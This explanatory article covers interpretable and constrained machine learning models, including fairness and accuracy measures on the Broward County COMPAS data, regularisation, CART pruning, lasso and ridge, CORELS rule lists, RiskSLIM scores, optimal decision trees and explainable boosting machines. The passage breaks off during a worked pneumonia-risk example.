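# Making machine learning models simpler and more constrained for safety and fairness, and what it costs in accuracy

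## What a simpler or constrained model is, and how it is judged

A machine learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to approve loans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Some models are short enough to print on a card, while others contain millions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they turn a person's details into a prediction. To make a model easier to understand, its builders can cap its size, rule out certain relationships between its inputs and predictions, or train it so that people can inspect how it reaches a prediction. Each of these methods narrows the choice of models, which can make the result less accurate but doesn't always. How often it does has long been disputed.

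Much of the research on fairness uses data from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), an American tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica described the scores as derived from 137 questions, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. California's corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, and in June 2026 the state's technology department listed it among six high-risk automated systems in state agencies.

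The public data come from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, so the data record arrests rather than crimes. Their file of two-year outcomes covers 7,214 defendants, and researchers have been testing methods on it ever since.

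### Training, testing and overfitting

Suppose someone wants to build a rival to COMPAS from this file. Each defendant has features, such as age and number of earlier offences, and an outcome, which is a new arrest or none. The model f turns the features x into a prediction f(x) by means of parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. A loss function φ puts a figure on how bad each prediction was. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss on past cases as small as possible:

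loss(f) = (1/n) × Σ φ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases and yᵢ is the outcome in case i. A model in use should have a low expected loss on people outside the data, but nobody can calculate that loss directly. Builders therefore estimate it by holding back some of the cases, called the test set, and measuring the loss on them after training.

The models come in a few families. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, then converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "younger than 23?" or "more than three earlier offences?", and ends each path with a prediction. Boosted trees are many small trees, often hundreds, built one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds their outputs. A neural network passes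 the features through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the training data that will not recur. A model underfits when it is too rigid to capture a real pattern. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates both with simulated data in which the true relationship was curved and two features interacted. A linear regression underfit, with a high error on both the training and test data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, overfit, with a low error on the training data and a much higher one on the test data.

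Developers control a model's flexibility through hyperparameters, which are settings they fix before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Trying fifty settings and keeping the one that does best on the test set amounts to training on the test set. To avoid this, Molnar and colleagues call for nested resampling, which uses an inner split of the data to choose the settings and an outer split to measure the result.

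Regularisation is any penalty or limit in training that favours simpler models. A common form minimises loss(f) + λΩ(f), where Ω measures the complexity of the model f (the number of leaves on a tree, say) and the hyperparameter λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. Often the aim is sparsity, meaning few features, rules or non-zero weights. The penalty never improves the fit to the training data, but it can improve the fit to the test data by reducing overfitting, which is the basic reason a simpler model is sometimes more accurate.

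### What "interpretable" means

Researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three things they might mean:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has a plain meaning by itself.
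- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

A model can have one of these without the others. Mathematicians understand well how a linear model is fitted, but no one could work through one with ten thousand features by hand, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three senses, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can trace each whole tree.

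An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow. A post-hoc explanation is an approximate account that a separate method produces after training, such as a ranking of the features that mattered most. These methods are attractive because they work on a model of any size and don't change its accuracy, but it can be unclear what their explanations measure. Molnar and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict a target from 20 features of pure noise, all unrelated to it. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, showed that the model relied on the noise. Permutation importance, which measures how much the test error grows when a feature is scrambled, showed that no feature mattered. Both results were right, since the model used the noise but the noise did not help it predict the target. Someone who saw only one result could easily draw the wrong conclusion.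 The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations.

COMPAS is also a trade secret, so its formula would be opaque to a defendant even if it had only five terms.

### Two kinds of guardrail

A training guardrail is a rule that limits which relationships the model can learn during training. The builder of the COMPAS rival might require that predicted risk never fall as the number of earlier offences rises while everything else stays the same (a monotonic constraint), or might list which features the model can combine (an interaction constraint). A runtime guardrail checks the model in operation without changing it. It might send a case to a human whenever the defendant's age is missing, or block a chatbot's reply that contains instructions for making a weapon.

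Built-in constraints and runtime checks also fail differently. A monotonic constraint built into the model's structure holds for every input, including unusual ones, but only for the relationship someone specified. A runtime check can catch problems that are hard to write into training, but it can also miss them.

### Measuring fairness: the ProPublica finding

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. They based this on a confusion table, which compares predictions with outcomes. Their table counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

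| Group and outcome | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest who had been scored as higher risk. It was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants, so this kind of error also favoured white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the conclusion of racial bias, arguing that the scores are about equally accurate for both groups and that a higher-risk score means much the same thing in each.

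The same table supports the vendor's arithmetic too. Of the people with a higher-risk score, 63% of black and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, a share known as the positive predictive value (PPV). The two sets of figures can both be true because the groups' overall rates of new arrest differ, at 51% and 39%. If p is that rate and TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders with a higher-risk score, then it follows from the definitions that

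false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If both groups have the same PPV and TPR, the false positive rate for black defendants will still be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. No adjustment to an imperfect model can make all three measures equal while the groups' arrest rates differ, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters.

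Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, is the simplest fairness criterion and requires that the same share of each group receive a given prediction. COMPAS is far from meeting it, since it rates 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants as higher risk. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to the criterion. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the percentages matched. Even a perfect predictor would violate it if the true outcome is more common in one group than the other.

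Their alternative compares only people with the same outcome. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Equal opportunity is weaker and applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. For COMPAS that outcome is no new arrest, and in that group 55% of black and 77% of white defendants had a low score. These figures are the false positive rates subtracted from 100%, so ProPublica's complaint is in effect that COMPAS fails equal opportunity. The direction of the gap depends on how the outcome is coded. If a new arrest is coded as 1 and the usual formula is applied mechanically, the comparison is between the 72% of black and 52% of white rearrested defendants who had a high score, and the gap points the other way.

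All of these measures assume that the recorded outcome is the truth. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will pass the equal opportunity test and reproduce the difference in its predictions.

### Measuring accuracy

False positive rates depend on the cut-off between low and higher risk. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk, the rates were 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ProPublica calculated a similar measure, concordance, which also takes account of the time until arrest. Concordance was 63.6% for the three risk bands and 66.4% for the full ten-point score, which is modest. Northpointe's own study had reported 68% and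 cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. Concordance was nearly the same for white defendants (62.5%) and black defendants (62.3%), so a tool can rank both groups equally well and still have a false positive rate twice as high in one of them.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged, although the forecasts may now be badly wrong. The Brier score, which is sensitive to such errors, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the arrest happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so calculating a Brier score for them requires converting them first.

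The Broward file has an error that affects only some of these measures. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders in the file. The correct reoffending rate is 36.2%, not the file's 45.1%. Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the main finding on race stands. The correction does lower the positive predictive values, from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. A model trained on the uncorrected file will tend to predict too much reoffending for everyone, and testing it on data from the same file will not reveal the problem.

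### The Rashomon set

Whether a constraint costs accuracy depends on how many good models there are to choose from. Take a class F of models, for example all decision trees up to five levels deep, and find the one with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is every f in F for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(best f) + ε

with ε a small margin that the builder picks. If loss is the share of wrong predictions and the builder will accept any model within one percentage point of the best, ε is 0.01. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives 1–3% as typical. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways.

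Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that when this set is large, it probably contains models with other virtues, such as sparsity, monotonicity or fairness. Finding one can be computationally very hard, so they suggest an easier check first. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on the data without overfitting, the set is probably large and the search is worthwhile. On 52 public data sets, they also enlarged the class F by using deeper trees or higher-degree polynomials. In every one, training error fell at first, then levelled off as the share of F inside the Rashomon set began to shrink.

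The definition compares models only with the best in F, so if F contains only shallow trees, every model in the set may be worse than a boosted model outside F. On the Broward file, an ε of 0.01 allows about 72 more wrong predictions than the best model makes, but two models in the set can disagree about far more than 72 defendants if they make similar numbers of errors.

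## Limiting the size of a model, since 1984

In 1984 the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues published CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method that grows a large decision tree and then cuts it back. Most later work on small models also penalizes size and checks whether each addition improves the model enough to justify the penalty. Nanfack (2022), in *Constraint Enforcement on Decision Trees and its Application to Global Explainability*, classes limits on size and depth as structure-level constraints, separate from rules about particular features, such as monotonic constraints. A size limit doesn't restrict which features a model uses, so a tree with four leaves can still split on race.

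### Pruning a decision tree

CART grows its tree greedily. At each step it tries every available test and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes at that moment, without revisiting earlier choices. It keeps splitting until the leaves, where the paths end, hold only a few cases each, and then prunes the tree. It doesn't stop earlier, when no test helps much, because a test that looks useless can make the next one very useful. For example, suppose people reoffend when they are young or have a long record, but not both. If each condition applies to half the people, independently of the other, neither predicts reoffending by itself, and a tree that stopped when no test helped would stop before its first split.

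The pruning step looks for the smaller tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves

For example, a tree with 12 leaves might get 18% of the training cases wrong, and a pruned version with 4 leaves 20%. At λ = 0.001, the penalized error (the error rate plus λ for each leaf) is 0.18 + 0.012 = 0.192 for the large tree and 0.20 + 0.004 = 0.204 for the small one, so the large tree is preferred. At λ = 0.005, the values are 0.24 and 0.22, and the small tree is preferred. The eight extra leaves reduce the error rate by two percentage points, so the trees are tied at λ = 0.02/8 = 0.0025. In the Broward County file, that λ means each extra leaf has to correct about 18 predictions.

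CART doesn't need to try every value of λ. For each branch, it calculates how much the training error would rise per leaf removed if the whole branch were collapsed into a single leaf. It collapses the branch with the smallest rise, recalculates, and repeats until only one leaf remains. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, each with the lowest total of error and size penalty for some range of λ. The builder then chooses one by cross-validation, which means dividing the training data into, say, ten parts, fitting on nine, measuring the error on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been held out once. If the two percentage points in the example came from overfitting, they will disappear on the held-out parts, and the small tree will be more accurate. Someone who wants a readable tree can also choose a higher λ than the one cross-validation selects and see how much accuracy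 is lost.

However, all the candidates are cut-down versions of one greedily grown tree, so if CART picked a poor first test, every tree in the series except the single leaf has that test too.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net

Builders limit a linear model by penalising its coefficients, the weights on its features. Ridge regression, which dates from 1970, adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the loss. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds λ times the sum of their absolute values. Both pull coefficients towards zero, but only the lasso regularly sets some to exactly zero, which removes those features from the model. Builders usually put all features on a common scale first, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether age is in months or years.

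The difference is easiest to see when the features are orthonormal, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have the same length as vectors, because each coefficient then has its own separate solution. Let b be the coefficient that the model would have without a penalty. The lasso picks the β that minimises ½(β − b)² + λ|β|, and the answer is

β = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ, 0)

This is soft-thresholding: move every coefficient towards zero by λ, and stop at zero if it gets there. With a ridge penalty of ½λβ², the answer is b/(1 + λ), which shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion. At λ = 0.4 the results are:

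| No penalty | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.21 |

The absolute-value penalty keeps the third coefficient at exactly zero. Moving it from zero towards −0.3 improves the fit at a rate of 0.3 per unit, but increases the penalty by 0.4 per unit from the first step. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, where its slope is λβ. A small first step therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, and any feature that is even slightly useful gets a non-zero coefficient.

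The lasso also shrinks the large coefficient from 2.0 to 1.6, even though this feature clearly belongs in the model. Many model builders therefore use the lasso only to choose the features, then refit the model without the penalty.

The lasso's choices are unstable when features are correlated. If a dataset contains the same feature twice and the two weights must add up to 1, the lasso penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.3 and 0.7, because the absolute values add up to 1 in each case. When two features are nearly identical, such as counts of past arrests and of past charges, small chance variations in the data determine which one stays in the model, and a new sample can reverse the choice. A reader who sees arrests in the model but not charges might wrongly conclude that charges don't matter. Ridge regression avoids this problem because it penalizes the squares of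 the weights, which add up to 1 for weights of 1 and 0 but only 0.5 for equal weights, so it spreads the weight across both features. It also keeps every feature. The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, combines the two penalties. It can still drop features, but it tends to keep or drop correlated ones together, so it usually keeps more features than the lasso.

### Settings that limit boosted trees

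Builders restrain boosted trees with several settings at once. XGBoost, a widely used program for building such trees, scores each proposed split by a formula that contains two penalties:

gain = ½ [G₁²/(H₁ + λ) + G₂²/(H₂ + λ) − (G₁ + G₂)²/(H₁ + H₂ + λ)] − γ

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two sides of the split. When the model minimises squared error, G is the sum of the errors left over from earlier trees and H is the number of cases. Suppose each side has 20 cases, with errors that add up to +10 on one side and −10 on the other. With λ = 1, the bracket comes to 100/21 + 100/21 − 0 = 9.52. The split is kept if the split penalty, γ, is below half of that, 4.76. λ shrinks the leaf values, as in ridge regression, so each leaf here corrects the error by 10/21 = 0.48 instead of 10/20 = 0.5.

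For yes-or-no outcomes, H is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases, where p is the current predicted probability. The minimum leaf weight is a floor on H, so the number of cases a leaf needs depends on p. A floor of 1 requires four cases with p = 0.5, which contribute 0.25 each, or about a hundred with p = 0.01.

| Setting | What it limits | Does it make the model readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | Tests on each path | At depth 1, yes; otherwise hardly |
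| Minimum leaf weight | Leaves that rest on little evidence | No |
| Split penalty γ | Splits that barely reduce the loss | No, unless there are very few trees |
| Learning rate | The share of each tree's correction that counts | No, and a low rate calls for more trees |
| Early stopping | The number of trees | Only if it stops after a handful |

Early stopping ends training when the loss on a validation set has not improved for some number of rounds, such as 50. The validation set is a group of cases kept out of both the training and the test data.

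These settings are good at reducing overfitting, and a boosted model that uses them well may be much more accurate on new cases, but its predictions are still hard to follow. A thousand trees of depth 3 can have 8,000 leaves, and to work out one prediction by hand, a person would have to run up to 3,000 tests and add a thousand numbers. Each tree is easy to read but means little by itself, because it only corrects what the earlier trees got wrong. Trees of depth 1 are the exception, because each one tests a single feature. All the trees that test age add up to one curve for age, and a person can look at the curve instead of the trees.

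### Rule lists with a proof

When CART or a related method produces a small tree that performs badly, the cause may be that no small tree fits the data, or that the greedy search missed a good one. From the 2010s, Rudin and several colleagues built search methods that distinguish these cases by finding the best small model of a given kind and proving it optimal.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, did this for rule lists, which are chains of if-then statements in which the first match decides. Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), minimises

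share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

so λ = 0.01 means that an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions. The program starts from a stock of candidate conditions. For the Broward data these were about 122 statements with one or two parts, such as "aged 18–20 and male". Even that modest stock allows 1.8 million different lists of three rules and almost 25 billion lists of five.

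CORELS uses branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. It builds lists one rule at a time and discards a partial list as soon as no list that begins with it can beat the best one found so far. Once a rule applies to a defendant, no later rule can change the prediction, so a partial list's mistakes are permanent. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If the first two rules of a new list already misclassify 34.2% of all defendants, the total will be at least 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, whatever rules follow. CORELS therefore discards the pair and every longer list that begins with it.

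Other bounds remove more. A rule that catches less than a share λ of the cases can't reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it, which at λ = 0.005 rules out any rule that catches fewer than about 31 of the 6,217 defendants in a training set. If a hundred defendants have identical features and 40 of them were arrested again, every possible list will get at least 40 wrong, and the program can count those errors in advance. The same opening rules in a different order catch the same people, so only the best order needs to stay in the search. Angelino and colleagues found that without this last shortcut they couldn't solve most problems of a reasonable size. When no partial lists remain, the best list found is optimal. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from the candidate conditions.

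They tested CORELS on the 6,907 Broward defendants with complete records, using ten-fold cross-validation. In seven of the ten rounds the search returned these rules, sometimes in another order:

- If the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–22 and has 2–3 earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than 3 earlier offences, predict a new arrest.
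- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The lists from the other three rounds had one more rule, for people aged 23–25 with 2–3 earlier offences. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of the held-out defendants. COMPAS was right for 66.0%, counting medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. The half-point gap is not meaningful, because results varied by almost two percentage points from round to round. Predicting no new arrest for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. None of the standard methods in the comparison, which included random forests and boosted trees, did statistically significantly better than CORELS. An even shorter list, which used only age and earlier offences, was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

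The comparison calls for some caution. CORELS learned its rules from other defendants in the same file, whereas the COMPAS scores date from before any of the outcomes. Both figures also come from a version of the file that Barenstein later found to contain too many reoffenders. COMPAS ranks people on ten levels, while the list gives only a yes or a no, so a first-time defendant of 50 and a man of 30 with three earlier offences get the same answer from it. Still, a model of three rules does as well as COMPAS on the same yes-or-no task, so predicting rearrest in Broward County did not require a secret formula and a long questionnaire.

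How long a proof takes depends heavily on λ. Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on predicting whether officers would find a weapon, using data from 29,595 police stops in New York and 46 candidate conditions.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to finish the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

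The program spent most of its time ruling out alternatives to a list it had already found. Its developers warn on the CORELS website that a full search may be infeasible on large data sets. Users can stop the search early, which gives up the guarantee, but the program can still report an upper limit on how much of the search remains.

### Scores with small whole numbers

Doctors have long used another kind of small model, the point score. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of a stroke. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. The total runs from 0, for a risk of 1.9%, to 6, for a risk of 18.2%. An 80-year-old with diabetes who has already had a stroke scores 4, for a risk of 8.5%. Anyone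 can add up the points without a calculator and see at once how a different answer would change the score.

A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other builders fit an ordinary regression, keep the largest coefficients and round them. Goel and colleagues did this with New York police stops, reducing a regression with 7,705 variables to 98 and then to three. Their model gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights or sounds of criminal activity, which allows only six cut-offs for deciding whom to search. Angelino and colleagues found that every cut-off of 2 or more recovered less than a quarter of the weapons, and that a cut-off of 1 meant searching more than 30% of the people stopped. Rounding left no option between these, whereas the CORELS lists recovered at least 40% of the weapons while searching well under 25% of the people stopped.

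Ustun and Rudin's answer was to search directly for the best whole-number points. Their earlier method, SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Models), produces yes-or-no predictions. As *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) sets out, the objective is roughly

share of cases misclassified + λ₀ × number of non-zero points + λ₁ × sum of absolute points

with every coefficient restricted to a range of integers. The number of non-zero points is the quantity that matters for readability, and the lasso's absolute-value penalty is only a convenient substitute for it. The last term in SLIM has a humbler use. Points of 1 and 2 give the same decisions as points of 2 and 4 if the cut-off doubles as well, and a small λ₁ makes the program prefer the smaller numbers.

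RiskSLIM, the successor to SLIM, predicts probabilities. It keeps the penalty for each feature used but replaces the count of mistakes with the logistic loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more than less confident ones. The model adds a fixed starting value to the points and converts the total, s, to a risk using 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a total of 0 means a 50% risk and −2 means 12%. If the starting value and the points for each feature must be whole numbers from −5 to 5, ten available features allow 11¹¹, or about 285 billion, possible scoring systems.

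Users can also add their own requirements, such as capping the number of features, allowing one feature only together with another, or limiting the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If the best score that meets the requirements is poor, the proof of optimality shows that the requirements are the cause and that a better search would not have helped, which users cannot conclude from a score produced by rounding.

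The search uses cutting planes. The logistic loss, plotted against the points, forms a bowl, and a flat plane that touches the bowl at one place lies below it everywhere else. Several such planes together roughly approximate the bowl from below. The basic algorithm finds the whole-number points that minimize this approximation, calculates the true loss there, adds a new plane at that place and repeats. The minimum of the approximation is a lower bound on the best possible loss, the lowest true loss found so far is an upper bound, and the search stops when the two meet. The program uses the data only when it adds a plane, so for a fixed number of features the running time grows in proportion to the number of cases.

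In practice the basic algorithm got stuck, because it had to solve each crude problem completely and each was harder than the one before. On simulated data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor score after six hours. Ustun and Rudin's improved version splits the possible points into regions, solves an easier problem that allows fractions in each one, and drops regions that can't beat the best score so far. On the same data it came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and reached it after 234 minutes, then spent the rest of the six hours narrowing the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the optimum. They chose this problem because it was hard, and on many real data sets the method finished in minutes. With Massachusetts General Hospital, they used it to build a score for seizure risk in intensive care.

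### Optimal trees

A rule list is a decision tree in which one branch ends at every step. General trees are a much larger class, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) extended the CORELS approach to trees with yes-or-no features. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced GOSDT, a method designed to be faster and to accept goals other than accuracy, including AUC.

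GOSDT minimises loss + λ × number of leaves, the same kind of objective as in CART's pruning, but it considers every tree instead of only pruned versions of one. This works because the two sides of a split are separate problems. Once the tree has divided defendants by age, the best subtree for the younger ones doesn't depend on the subtree for the older ones. Different sequences of tests can also lead to the same problem. "Under 23, then more than three earlier offences" picks out the same people as the two tests in reverse order. GOSDT identifies each problem by the people in it, so it solves each one only once.

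For each problem, GOSDT keeps a lower and an upper limit on the lowest achievable penalized error. The upper limit starts at the penalized error of a single leaf that predicts the more common outcome. The lower limit starts at λ plus the errors that no model can avoid on people with identical features. Suppose the lower limits of the two sides add up to 0.33 after a split on age, while the upper limits add up to 0.31 after a split on earlier offences. Age can't be the best first test, so the program drops it without solving either side. If the user stops GOSDT early, it reports the remaining gap between the limits, which shows how far from optimal the tree could be.

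On Monk 2, a classic test problem, CART built a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT one with 9, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were only one or two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, although the gap reached ten points on some data sets. Nobody can tell in advance which data sets will have the large gaps, which is a fair argument for searching for an optimal tree whenever the computation is feasible.

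An exact search for the best decision tree is often impractical. With k yes-or-no features and a depth of d, it may have to consider on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems. For a depth of 5, that is about 100 million with 20 features and 320 billion with 100. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical limit for an answer within about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features. Numerical features enlarge the search, because each possible cut-off on age or income becomes a separate feature. Some programs save time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues showed that this can exclude the best tree. On a small data set they constructed to show this, the best possible training accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%.

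Babbar and colleagues found a faster compromise. They examined large numbers of near-optimal trees and saw that the tests close to the leaves were mostly the ones a greedy method would have picked, while those near the root often were not. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches exhaustively only for the first levels of the tree, assuming that the rest will be built greedily. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On data about bicycle hire in Washington, with trees up to five levels deep, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds and SPLIT around 10, with similar results on test data. A variant that looks only one level ahead at each step took about a second. SPLIT does not guarantee that its tree is the best possible, but Babbar and colleagues proved that on some data it comes close to perfect accuracy where a purely greedy tree does little better than chance. Greedy methods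 can fail in this way on patterns like the one at the start of this section, where the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

They count leaves rather than levels because of what readers prefer. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that they cite, people rated trees with fewer leaves as easier to interpret, and among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred the deeper ones. A strict depth limit, which most exact methods need to finish, can therefore exclude trees that people would find easier to read.

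A tree can also be large because the format is inefficient for some rules. A tree needs many leaves to express "at least three of these six conditions", for example, because it has to repeat the same tests in different branches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes decision diagrams, in which separate branches can rejoin, so the same rule takes up much less space.

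About a dozen rival programs have appeared since GOSDT, and it has been hard to tell why some are faster than others. Lin and colleagues credited part of their speed to working on the most promising problem first, but GOSDT was later overtaken by programs that finish one branch before starting the next. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) compares 18 search orders in a single program, so that little else differs. For predicting categories, the best order gave better trees than existing methods when the search had to stop early. For predicting quantities, it cut the running time by more than a factor of ten. The program also handles numerical features directly. General-purpose optimisation software, the older route to optimal trees, is still typically limited to fewer than a thousand cases and three levels.

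Faster searches also make it practical to compute much of the Rashomon set, the set of all near-best trees, instead of finding one good tree. A version of SPLIT does this approximately. Babbar and colleagues used it to measure how much each feature matters across the set, repeating the calculation on ten resampled copies of each data set. The time fell from four hours to about three minutes for the bicycle data, and from 152 seconds to 18 for COMPAS. All 27 trees it returned for COMPAS belonged to the true Rashomon set. On a data set about HIV, only 243 of 460 did, although nearly all the others missed the margin by less than 0.01.

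## Additive models that people can read and correct, since 2012

Boosted trees of depth 1, which add up to one curve per feature, belong to a family of models that statisticians have used since the 1980s, generalised additive models, or GAMs. Their general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of yes. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions add up. For yes-or-no outcomes that scale is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

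Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani built the first of these models in 1986, according to the history in Zhang, Martinelli and John's *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025). They drew the curves with splines, which are smooth by design, and refitted each curve in turn to what the others left unexplained. In 2012 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and Johannes Gehrke replaced the splines with small boosted trees, which can follow sudden jumps, and a year later they and Giles Hooker added terms for pairs of features. The version most people use today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of the free InterpretML software.

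### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, set out the procedure with the software's default settings:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case, the log-odds of the overall rate.
2. Calculate the errors, and fit a tree with at most three leaves to them, using only the first feature. Add 1% of the tree's output to the model.
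3. Recalculate the errors and do the same with the second feature, then the third, and so on. After the last feature, return to the first. Continue for up to 5,000 rounds, or until 50 rounds pass with no improvement on validation data.
4. Add up all the trees for each feature to get a single stepped curve.
5. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors for every possible pair of features, rank the pairs by how much they help, and train surfaces for the best few in the same rotation.
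6. Shift each curve and surface so that it averages zero over the training data, and move the difference into β₀.

The software also trains several copies of the model on different samples of the data and averages them, which reduces the effect of chance patterns in any one sample and gives each curve error bars.

Ordinary boosting would pick the most useful feature at every step, so the model could attribute all of a weaker feature's effect to a stronger one correlated with it. Rotating through the features gives each one a turn. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applied an EBM to satellite images of storm clouds, points out that the order of the turns hardly matters because each step is so small.

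To make a prediction, a person reads one number off each graph and adds them up. In the pneumonia model described below, the baseline is about −2.2, a 10% risk of death. An age of 86 adds 0.35, a temperature above 41.5 °C adds a point or more, and very low diastolic blood pressure can add as much as a point. With 1.0 for each of the last two, and nothing from the other features, the total is

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.15

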